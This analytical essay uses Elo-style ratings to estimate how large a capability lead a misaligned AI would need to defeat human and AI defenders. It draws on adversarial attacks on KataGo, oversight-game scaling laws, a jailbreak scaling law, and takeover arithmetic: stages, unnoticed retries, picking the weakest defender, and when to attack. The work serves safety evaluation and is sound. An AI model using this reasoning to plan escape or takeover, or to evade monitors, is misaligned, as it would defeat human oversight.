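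The two-role form of multidimensional Elo would add a product uᵢwⱼ to the difference between attack and defence ratings. The term u could measure how far an attack departs from readable language, and w how poorly a defence works against such attacks. An evaluator would need many more attackers and defenders to tell whether one product is enough.

### An opponent who isn't in the pool

A table of win rates can be perfectly additive and still leave out an opponent whose results would break that additivity. The best-studied case comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. An adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run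 KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, this adversary lost every game.

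A second adversary, trained against the repaired program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chances of winning above 99% for most of the game and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary also beats KataGo without the passing repair, as the table shows. Visits in the table are roughly the positions that KataGo examines before each move.

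| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 623 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 263 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 164 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won most of its games against KataGo at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

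Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. If ratings were additive, a novice who beats the adversary would also beat KataGo at 4,096 visits more than 97% of the time, but in reality such a player would have essentially no chance.

The adversary's advantage was also specific to KataGo. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These results put it 476 and 575 points behind them, although it was 623 points ahead of KataGo. But a human could also exploit KataGo's weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the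 start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with ring-shaped groups as the starting point for a small share of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even though KataGo was using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

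Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then a version of KataGo to resist it. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. New adversaries beat or seriously threatened every version.

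| Defended version | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 108 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 42 |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | −56 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 220 |

The repairs clearly improved KataGo's defence. The win rate of 56% at 65,536 visits compares with 82% for the original adversary against unrepaired KataGo, even at a million visits. *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the work, reports that the adversary in the first row won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But none of these versions was close to safe from an opponent that a novice can beat.

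Over the nine rounds, each version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries when given at least 16 visits, and each adversary usually beat all the earlier versions. The results looked orderly apart from a few adversaries that did poorly against the version they had trained on, so an evaluator relying on ratings could have concluded that the final version was close to secure. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against it, using less than 5% of the compute used for the defence, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits.

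There is some disagreement about the cause of the weakness. In *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, learn a shortcut for judging groups that fails on rings, and that rings are too rare in training to correct it. The vision transformer is not convolutional and has the same weakness, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. *ResTNet* (2024) proposes a network that mixes the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable on some ring positions.

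The developer also argued, in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, that most of the new attacks are variants of the same ring weakness, so one shouldn't read much into which variant an adversary finds. That seems right, and it makes the failure narrower than a list of successful attacks suggests. But the ring weakness is not the only one, since one adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with a method that involves no ring.

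### How much general strength still predicts

These adversaries are exceptions, and in ordinary play the stronger player nearly always wins. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and more time, because humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. Shin won 2–1 with this handicap, and ratings based on ordinary games would have predicted that he needed one. A 2020 study by Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, summarised by Vadori and Savani, found that cycles in many real games are common at middling skill and rare at the top. The correlation between attack and defence ability in CyberArena also suggests a strong general factor.

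The Go results are compatible with this, because programs that train to play well in general can form an orderly ranking even if a program that trains against one opponent beats that opponent and hardly anyone else. To assess takeover risk, we need to know which kind of attacker a misaligned AI would be. The Go adversary needed a fixed target that it could query without limit, and more than 2,000 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Its target, KataGo, had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the weaknesses they found. A CyberArena attacker had an hour with its opponent. But a misaligned AI whose monitor is a copy of itself, or a model that it can run freely, could practise against that monitor until its computing budget ran out.

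In that situation, the attacker's measured strength could be badly misleading. The adversary played Go at a beginner's level, but the people and the training process that produced it were very capable. An AI using the same approach might attack with a weak, specialised program, and the relevant capability would be that of the AI that designed the program.

A defender that changes may be harder to exploit. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, developing the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest updating the defender while the adversary is still learning, so that the adversary has no fixed target. They also think that training a Go program on enough attacks might secure it fully, although nobody has done this yet.

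Experiments could show how cyclic the contests between AI attackers and defenders are. The easiest would copy the test by Bertrand and colleagues, hiding a fifth of the pairings in a large table and checking whether a model with interactions predicts them better than separate attack and defence ratings do. If it doesn't, additive ratings are good enough for the systems in the table. For tables without separate roles, Hamilton and colleagues offer a measure that divides the size of the cyclic part plus 1 by the size of the rating part plus 1. Values above 1 mean that the cyclic part is larger. The measure is 0.69 for the example from Lanctot and colleagues and 1.59 for the 80–70–60 cycle. In Hamilton and colleagues' simulations, a close estimate took more than 1,000 contests per pairing, which is practical for short exchanges between chatbots but not for day-long attacks on a network.

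Neither test would find an attacker that nobody has entered. To find one, evaluators would have to give some attackers a budget to practise against one particular defender and record how the win rate rises with the budget. Methods that search for weaknesses using less compute could also help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations that a game-playing program handles badly and needs no training. The evaluators should then run each successful attacker against other defenders of similar general capability. An attacker that wins 97% of contests against its target and 5% against the others has found a specific flaw, and its high win rate is weak evidence of its general capability. If weak attackers can find such flaws on small budgets, general capability will be a poor guide to who wins. If success takes a budget comparable to the one used to train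 the defender, or disappears once the defender can adapt, ordinary ratings will be a much safer basis for estimating a capability gap.

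## From contest ratings to general capability

Ratings compare attackers and defenders only within one kind of contest, even when they predict its results well. An attacker rated 400 points above a defender could have a small or large lead in general capability. The size of that lead depends on how fast attack and defence ratings rise as systems become more capable, and on the scale used to measure capability.

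### How a capability gap becomes a rating difference

Let g be a system's general capability on some chosen scale. Suppose that attack ratings rise with g along a straight line of slope m_A, and defence ratings along another of slope m_D:

attack rating = α + m_A·g_attacker

defence rating = δ + m_D·g_defender

The rating difference D is the first minus the second. The attacker's capability equals the defender's plus the gap, so

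D = m_A·gap + (m_A − m_D)·g_defender + (α − δ).

The last term is constant for a given kind of contest. The middle term is zero only if the two slopes are equal. If the slopes differ, the same gap gives different results at different levels of capability. Two laboratories could each test an attacker 100 points ahead of its defender and get opposite results only because one used newer systems.

Setting the gap to zero gives the role handicap, the attacker's shortfall against an equally capable defender:

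handicap = (m_D − m_A)·g + (δ − α).

So the handicap also changes with capability unless the slopes are equal. Rearranging gives the gap that an attacker needs for a rating advantage of D:

gap = (D + handicap) / m_A,

where the handicap is the one at the defender's level of capability.

Suppose both slopes are 0.5, the handicap is 200 rating points, and the attacker needs odds of 10 to 1, which is a 400-point rating advantage. It must then be rated 600 points higher than an attacker that equals the defender in capability. At a slope of 0.5, each rating point takes two points of capability, so the required capability gap is 1,200 points.

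If m_D is 0.7 instead, each further 100 points of defender capability raise the defence rating by 70, while an attacker that keeps the same capability gap gains only 50 rating points. The attacker falls 20 rating points behind and needs 40 more points of capability to recover them. If defenders improve by 500 points, the required gap grows from 1,200 to 1,400. If the slopes were 0.7 for attack and 0.5 for defence, the handicap would shrink by 20 rating points for every 100 points of capability that both sides gained. It would disappear after 1,000 points, and beyond that attackers would have the advantage over equally capable defenders.

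An evaluator can estimate both slopes from contests by fitting one line to the attack ratings against g and another to the defence ratings. To test whether the gap alone is enough, the evaluator can regress the log-odds of each pairing on the attacker's capability and the defender's as two separate predictors. If their coefficients are equal and opposite, the middle term is zero.

Noise in the systems' measured capability, g, makes the required gap look too large because it flattens the fitted line, an effect called regression dilution. If a fifth of the variation in measured g is noise, a true slope of 0.5 will come out at about 0.4, and the 1,200-point gap will become 1,500, making defenders look safer than they are.

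### Floors, ceilings and flat lines

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates slopes of this kind in four games between language models. In each game, one model tries to get something past another that oversees it, so the first can count as the attacker and the second as the defender. The paper fits separate attack and defence ratings to the table of win rates and compares them with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which serves as g.

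"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" models a system's rating in a game as flat below some general capability g₁, rising in a straight line from g₁ to g₂, and flat again above g₂. The curve is flat at both ends because a small improvement doesn't help a system too weak to play at all, and a system that already plays perfectly can't get better. The paper first tests this curve on a counting game with a known perfect strategy, using programs written by the models to play each other. The ratings showed all three phases and levelled off once models found the perfect strategy.

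Most games will show only part of the curve, so Engels and colleagues compared four versions for each game: a plain line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and a line with both. They chose the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fit. This criterion favors an extra parameter only if it raises ln L by more than 1. That is lenient for a sample of 14 models, since the usual small-sample correction raises the total penalty for adding both a floor and a ceiling from 4 to about 7.4.

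A ceiling on attack ratings can make a required margin impossible to reach. In the example with slopes of 0.5, suppose that attack ratings stop rising 900 capability points above the defender. At that point the attacker has gained 450 rating points. After the 200-point handicap, its advantage is 250 points, which gives a win rate of 81%, and no larger capability gap would raise its odds to 10 to 1. An evaluator who tested only attackers below the ceiling would see a straight line and incorrectly report that a gap of 1,200 points gives those odds.

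The four games gave four different pictures.

| Game | Attack slope | Defence slope | Required gap as defenders improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | positive | steeper | grows |
| Debate before a judge | near zero | positive | no finite gap |
| Backdoor Code, hiding a fault in a program | steeper | small | shrinks |
| Wargames, a role-played escape | near zero | positive | no finite gap |

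When m_A is zero, the gap drops out of the equation for D, and the defender's own capability determines the result. With a small positive slope of 0.05, it would take 12,000 points of capability to produce the 600 rating points of the earlier example. A capability gap is therefore the wrong quantity to estimate for such a game. Defenders in it aren't necessarily safe, because a weak enough defender loses to every attacker.

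The flat lines may also be weak evidence about attack in general. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, so a stronger pair of debaters argues better for both the true answer and the false one. Engels and colleagues expected a flat line for this reason. A judge who picks at random is also right half the time, which limits how often debaters can win. In Wargames, Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated every game and decided whether the escape succeeded, and it may not have rewarded better play. Engels and colleagues tried changing the rules to make stronger attackers do better, but this had little effect, and they found that all the attackers used roughly similar strategies.

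The positive slope in Backdoor Code needs equally careful interpretation. An attempt must first be valid, meaning that the altered program still passes its ordinary tests and misbehaves on one chosen input. Stronger models won more often because more of their attempts were valid. Their valid attempts were no more likely to get past the defender than those of weaker models.

Invalid attempts can distort a forecast. Suppose that 40% of valid attempts get past a certain defender, whoever makes them. An attacker whose attempts are valid 20% of the time wins 8% of contests, which puts it 424 rating points behind the defender. One whose attempts are valid 80% of the time wins 32% and is 131 points behind. Even an attacker with no invalid attempts wins at most 40%, which leaves it 70 points behind. But a line through the first two results rises by 293 points and, if extended, wrongly predicts that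 a still stronger attacker will overtake the defender. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by recording invalid attempts separately and fitting the slope only to valid ones.

There is also little data. The 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 Arena points, and only 13 of them took part in Debate and Wargames. Google or Meta made 11 of the 14, so the data points are not fully independent. If attack ratings scattered around the fitted line by 60 points, which seems modest given how much role skill varies between models, a slope fitted to these 14 models would have a standard error of about 0.2. A slope of 0.5 would then have a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and the required gap in the earlier example could be from about 670 to 5,600 points, even if the handicap were known exactly.

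Any forecast for a large gap also extrapolates beyond the measured range. Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Arena points ahead of its overseer, and their estimates range from 9.4% for Wargames to 51.7% for Debate. That gap is nearly 50% larger than the one between their weakest and strongest models, and the calculation assumes that no rating levels off within it. They ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, so all the models they tested are far weaker than those in use now.

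### A curve fitted to jailbreak attempts

A larger set of contests comes from jailbreaking, in which an attacking model tries to get a target model to break its safety rules. Researchers tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target and fitted what they call a jailbreaking scaling law. It uses a different scale for g, the log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark of academic questions called MMLU-Pro. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly has g = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The fitted curve is

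log-odds of success = 1.73·gap − 0.79.

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds 31% of the time (log-odds of −0.79), so the attacking role carries a handicap of about 137 Elo points. Each unit of capability gap changes the log-odds of success by 1.73, or 300 Elo points. The table gives the gaps needed for three success rates and the corresponding benchmark scores.

| Success rate | Required gap | Attacker's score if the target scores 70% | Attacker's score if the target scores 90% |
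|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 79% | 93.4% |
| 90% | 1.73 | 93% | 98.1% |
| 99% | 3.11 | 98% | 99.5% |

This is the closest published result to a conversion from a capability gap to a chance of success. It has the right form, with a slope, a handicap and a scale measured outside the contest. Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. But four things limit how far the result can be applied.

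One is the scoring, which counts an attack as successful if the best of 25 tries succeeds. If the tries were independent, a 50% success rate would mean a 2.7% chance of success on each try, a 90% rate would mean 8.8%, and a 99% rate 17%. The attacker in the last row of the table would be a 798-point favourite over 25 tries but a 278-point underdog on a single try. Real tries are not independent, since some requests are easier to get past a target than others, so the single-try rates could be higher or lower. The difference is still large enough that nobody should read the 3.11 as the gap for an attacker that gets one try.

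The curve also depends only on the gap, which assumes that the slopes m_A and m_D are equal. Such a curve can fit well over a modest range of models even if the slopes differ somewhat, but the error would then appear as a steady drift in the handicap as both sides become more capable.

The researchers also tested the curve on held-out models. This is better evidence than a good fit to the pairs that produced the curve, but it supports the curve only for gaps of the size tested. Four of the targets were outliers whose benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well they resisted. Outliers are expected because safety training can change a defence rating a great deal while hardly changing general capability. In the previous section, two specially trained versions of one language model differed by 353 points against the PAIR attack. On this curve, that difference corresponds to a capability gap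 of about 1.2 units, more than two and a half times the gap that gives even odds.

Finally, the capability that matters may be narrower than what the score measures. Success in attacking correlated with scores on the social science questions of MMLU-Pro, which suggests that knowledge of people helps in jailbreaking. It would presumably help less in breaking into a server, so a curve fitted to jailbreaks gives little reason to expect a slope of 1.73, or any other particular slope, in contests between hackers and network defenders.

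### What to measure general capability with

The two studies chose different scales for g. General capability has no natural unit, as an essay with *General capability* in its title argues. A step up in a benchmark score can be a trivial gain or a huge one. Elo ratings can be converted into chances of winning, but not into a measure of anything else. The spacing between scores on an index built from many benchmarks comes from the assumptions of the model behind it.

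If an evaluator switches scales and fits the curve again, the predicted win rates for systems like those already tested will hardly change, but predictions beyond that range can differ greatly. Suppose three attackers can complete tasks of one, two and four hours and have attack ratings of 0, 100 and 200. If task length is measured in doublings, the ratings rise by exactly 100 points per doubling. If it is measured in hours, the best-fitting line rises by 64 points per hour and misses no rating by more than 22 points, which is within the noise of most rating tables. For an attacker that can complete 64-hour tasks, the line based on doublings predicts a rating of 600, and the line based on hours predicts about 4,060.

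**Preference ratings.** Chatbot Arena covers most well-known models and reports small statistical errors, although a handful of votes can change the order at the top. Its main weakness as a measure of g is that people vote for the answer they prefer, and when several models answer well, preference is a poor guide to which is more capable. *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the best models of six companies within 25 points of each other. At a 25-point gap, people prefer the higher-rated model's answer 53.6% of the time. With an attack slope of 0.5, the same gap would add 12.5 points to the attacker's rating and raise its win rate in an even contest from 50% to 51.8%.

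Large gaps on this scale may not be possible. A model 1,200 points ahead would have to win 99.9% of votes, but on many everyday questions two models can both give a good answer, and the vote is then close to a coin toss. So no two models might ever show the 1,200-point gap in the earlier example, however far apart their abilities. Engels and colleagues suspected that some of the irregularities in their counting game came from Arena ratings tracking human preferences instead of intelligence.

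Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per AI model. The index jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so a high score on a hard benchmark counts for more. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between index scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

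The index distinguishes between models that voters can't tell apart. In mid-June 2026, the best models from the same six companies ranged from 151.4 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. The dates of the two comparisons may not match exactly, but the ten-point spread on the index is half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Stronger models have come out since.

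The index also suits this purpose because it excludes benchmarks scored with Elo ratings, so contest results can't affect g through them. But its intervals are wide and lopsided, at 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index despite being very capable in its own field, and a system trained purely to attack might be such a model. Finally, the index gives each model one value regardless of how it is run. GPT-5.5 has 158.6 at both low and very high reasoning effort, so the index would overstate its capability in a contest run at low effort.

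The ratings from the three-model table of Jain and colleagues show how this works with real numbers, and how badly it can go.

| System | Index | Attack rating | Defence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 223 | 571 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 0 | 536 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 154 | 419 |

Defence ratings rise by about 14 points per index point, while attack ratings fall by about 5. The fall is more likely to be because GPT-5.4 refused to attack in some battles than because less capable models are better attackers. Without GPT-5.4, attack ratings rise by about 7 points per index point and defence ratings by about 16. At those rates, an attacker would need to be roughly 100 index points above Opus to beat Opus's defence at odds of 10 to 1, which is more than three times the 31-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.5 Pro.

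That figure is nearly useless, because a line through two systems can't show how far others would fall from it. Even for these two, the 69-point difference in attack has a standard error of about 40 points if all battles are independent, so the true attack slope could be zero, and the data put no upper limit on the required gap. A usable estimate would need attackers spread over perhaps 20 or 30 index points, all willing to attack.

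**Time horizons.** METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve for each agent that predicts success from that time. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A horizon is easier than an index to relate to, say, an attack that takes a human expert 20 hours, and its logarithm is a natural choice for g.

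The scale is least reliable at the top, where it would matter most. METR (2026) reports that its updated set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but it timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The confidence intervals for the best models are very wide, and the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. If the estimated times for long tasks are all too high, the strongest attackers seem further ahead of the others than they are, and the fitted slope is too low.

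Index points convert roughly into METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, GPT-5.5 Pro's 8.6-point lead over GLM-5.2, the highest-scoring model with freely downloadable weights on Epoch AI's list that June, would mean a horizon about 3.3 times as long. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top of the index rose by about 1.3 points a month, which by the same rule implies a doubling about every four months. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The rule may have drifted, but faster progress would explain the difference equally well.

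**Training compute**, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, has a true zero and a natural unit. But it is a poor measure for comparing the capability of models from different developers or dates, as some of Epoch AI's estimates show.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
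| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that compute is a poor measure of the capability gap. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but has a lower index, so a gap measured in compute would have the wrong sign. Training methods improved in the nine months between the two models, and methods differ between developers even at the same date. Compute works better for comparing models that one developer trained in the same way, where it could help in choosing attackers spread evenly over a wide range of g. Most of the newest models have no published compute estimate.

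Policy discussions often state a capability gap in time, for example how many months earlier defenders should get a new model than everyone else. This lag is the time since the best available model first reached the weaker side's level. GLM-5.2 had an index of 152.7 in June 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind. The interval around GLM-5.2's index runs from 149.0 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of two to ten months.

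GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for much more than three months. At the recent pace, three months is about four index points. The three-model table's unreliable attack slope of 7 implies that four points would move an even contest to about 54%. GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, which suggests that a modest lead can make a very large difference near the threshold of what attackers can do. These results can't supply a slope for contests with a defender.

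A required lead stated in months, unlike one stated on the other scales, goes out of date whenever the pace of AI progress changes, even if the contest stays the same. If an attack requires a gap of 12 index points, the attacker needs a lead of about nine months at 1.3 points a month, but only about four and a half if progress doubles in speed. Evaluators would do better to fit the slopes on an index or a time horizon and convert to months at the end, using the pace at the time. The lead that matters may also be missing from public lists, since a developer's unreleased model can be well ahead of anything outside defenders have.

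## How large a margin a takeover-relevant attack would need

With a fitted slope and a role handicap, an evaluator can calculate the capability gap an attacker needs to win one contest. A takeover would probably involve several contests, from a weak starting position, against defenders the attacker has some freedom to choose. Each of these factors can change the required margin by hundreds of rating points, so the evaluator first has to specify the attack.

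### What the attacker would have to win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeover in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, this may require being safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. In a contest between attacker and defenders, the attacker has to beat every defender that could stop it, including the strongest, and then keep winning.

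Sotala proposes a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is the ability to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI could reach it without being able to dominate anyone. A single success with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the manipulation of people would be enough. Sotala's threshold also depends on the world's defences, so it is a gap rather than a fixed level.

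Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, describes an AI takeover in stages. The AIs begin on servers that people can switch off. They first need a headquarters, meaning property where they can operate without being shut down, and then enough resources to overpower everyone else. Karnofsky lists several ways to get a headquarters, such as recruiting human allies or making a deal with a government. The AIs must therefore succeed at every stage but have a choice of routes within each.

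Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns probabilities to the premises of an argument for catastrophe. One premise, as worded in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), is that some AI systems' power-seeking will scale "(in aggregate)" until it permanently disempowers humanity. On this account, no single system has to win every contest, and the threat can continue after one system fails.

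These accounts don't establish how many contests there would be. Sotala notes that developers might release an AI voluntarily, for instance because competitors are doing so, and the AI would then not need to escape.

The probability of success an attacker would want is also uncertain. Karnofsky expects AIs to behave well until they can win decisively. But Sotala argues that an AI might attack with a slim chance of success if waiting would make its chances worse. Suppose an attack would have a 10% chance of succeeding now and a 30% chance next year, but the AI has only a 25% chance of still being able to act by then. Waiting gives it a 7.5% chance overall, so it does better to attack now, even though a 10% chance corresponds to a 382-point Elo deficit.

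### Stages and retries

If an attack has n independent stages and fails when any stage fails, an attacker needs a win rate of P^(1/n) at each stage to succeed overall with probability P. For a 50% chance of success over ten stages, the attacker must win each stage 93.3% of the time, which requires a lead of 458 points. The table shows the lead needed at each stage for three overall probabilities.

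| Stages | 50% overall | 90% overall | 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 382 | 798 |
| 10 | 458 | 790 | 1,199 |
| 32 | 664 | 993 | 1,401 |

The last row has one stage for each step in The Last Ones, an AISI range, though nobody defended that range. Once there are more than a few stages, doubling their number adds only about 120 points, so the estimate is fairly insensitive to miscounting them. An evaluator who counts 16 stages when there are 32 underestimates the required margin by about 120 points, roughly the same error as misjudging a 50% win rate as 67%.

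Retries have the opposite effect. If the attacker gets ten independent attempts at one stage and needs only one success, it has an even chance overall when each attempt succeeds 6.7% of the time, which corresponds to being 458 points behind the defender. The two figures are equal and opposite because the defender now has to win all ten times.

Having several routes through a stage helps the attacker in the same way as retries, because only one has to succeed. With ten stages and three independent routes through each, the attacker needs a lead of 66 points on each route, compared with 458 if each stage has only one route.

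Whether a retry is free depends on whether anyone notices the failure. Suppose the attacker can keep trying at a stage until it either succeeds or a defender notices a failed attempt and shuts it down. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders notice a share q of the failures, the odds of getting through the stage are

p / (q(1 − p)).

These are the odds of a single attempt divided by q. If defenders notice one failure in ten, the attacker's odds are ten times better, which is worth 400 points. The attacker then needs a lead of only 58 points per attempt to have an even chance of completing all ten stages. If defenders improve and notice half of all failures, the attacker needs another 280 points.

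The detection rate for failed attacks is therefore one of the most important quantities to measure, and a plain win rate does not include it. The formula probably overstates the value of retries. It assumes unlimited time and independent attempts, but a target that has resisted a hundred attempts is likely to resist the next one too.

In some conflicts, a side needs to win only most of the contests, not all of them. It then needs no lead to have an even chance, however many contests there are. A long series also magnifies small differences in skill. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) shows that a small rating lead in a single contest grows by a factor of about 1.5 in a best-of-three match and about 1.9 in a best-of-five, so a 100-point lead becomes about 190 points over five contests. Ratings from short tests could therefore understate how often the stronger side wins a long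 campaign.

### When stages succeed or fail together

A win rate of 93.3% could mean that the attacker beats every defender 93.3% of the time, or that it always beats 93.3% of defenders and never beats the rest. Both would produce the same rating in a tournament against many defenders. But a ten-stage attack on one defender would succeed 50% of the time in the first case and 93.3% of the time in the second, where an attacker that passes the first stage will also pass the other nine.

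Real defenders probably lie between these extremes. If the win rate varies across defenders according to a beta distribution (a standard way to model varying probabilities), and the outcomes of any two stages against the same defender have a correlation of 0.2, the ten-stage attack succeeds about 69% of the time.

The same correlation makes retries less useful. If 6.7% of defenders always lose and the rest never do, ten attempts against one defender have a 6.7% chance of at least one success, instead of the 50% they would have if attempts were independent. The attacker does better by spreading its attempts over ten defenders.

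Defences could also fail together because they rely on the same AI. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power, in which some AI systems resist an attacker, would help if the AIs coordinated with each other, including the ones that people were using for defence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defenders' AIs side with the attacker, which then passes every stage. Otherwise the attacker has even odds at each of ten stages, which gives it about one chance in a thousand of passing them all. Its overall chance is just over 10%, but a tournament in which every defender tries to win would measure only the one-in-a-thousand chance.

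*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that Carlsmith makes each premise of his argument conditional on the earlier ones. An evaluator can similarly avoid assuming independence by measuring the win rate at each stage only among attacks that got through the earlier stages against the same defender. Multiplying these conditional rates gives the correct overall probability even if the stages are correlated. In the example where defenders either always or never lose, the first rate is 93.3% and the other nine are 100%.

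The drawback is that this takes many runs. If attackers pass each of ten stages half the time, only about 1 attack in 500 reaches the last stage, so testers would have to start some runs partway through. They should start those runs from states that successful attacks reached, because a state set up by hand loses the correlation they are trying to measure.

### Choosing the target

An average win rate describes an attacker that meets defenders at random. If an attacker beats nineteen defenders 1% of the time and a twentieth 40% of the time, its average win rate is 2.95%, a deficit of 607 points. If it can tell which defender is weakest and attack only that one, its deficit is 70 points.

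Choosing the weak defender is worth 537 points here, but the attacker has to know which one it is. If it picks the weak defender half the time and a strong one otherwise, it wins 20.5% of the time, which puts it 235 points behind. If it can attack all twenty without an attack on one alerting the others, it has a 50.4% chance of at least one success.

The required margin depends on what counts as a takeover. For a single catastrophe, or for a first safe headquarters, any target may do, so the weakest defender largely determines the margin. With these twenty win rates, an attacker that can find the weakest defender has an even chance of success, and making the nineteen strong defenders ten times harder to beat would not change that. World domination requires beating all twenty, and the same attacker would have essentially no chance of doing so if the outcomes are independent.

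An attacker can also choose when to attack. If a company's defences are usually strong but weak for a few hours during a software update, an evaluator who tests them at random times will mostly measure the strong periods. Rating a defender separately in its worst known state would give a better estimate of what a patient attacker would face.

### Starting with fewer resources

A misaligned AI might begin with far less money, hardware and legal authority than the people trying to stop it. An evaluator can add this disadvantage to the role handicap if it can be expressed in rating points.

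Economists have formulas for this, called contest success functions, which turn each side's resources into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two kinds. In the older one, from Gordon Tullock, the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources, C₁ and C₂:

odds = (C₁/C₂)^m.

In Hirshleifer's alternative, they depend on the difference:

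log-odds = k(C₁ − C₂).

The constants m and k set how strongly resources affect the result. The difference form is the Elo curve, with each side's resources as its rating. The ratio form is the Bradley–Terry model with a strength of C^m, so the logarithm of resources acts as the rating. The two forms differ only in whether a rating point corresponds to a fixed amount of extra resources or a fixed percentage increase.

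The two forms' estimates can differ by thousands of points. If the attacker has 1 unit of resources and the defender has 100, the ratio form with m = 1 puts the attacker 800 points behind, and the difference form with k = 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in examples, puts it 688 points behind. If both sides' resources then grow tenfold, the ratio form still gives 800 points, but the difference form gives about 6,900.

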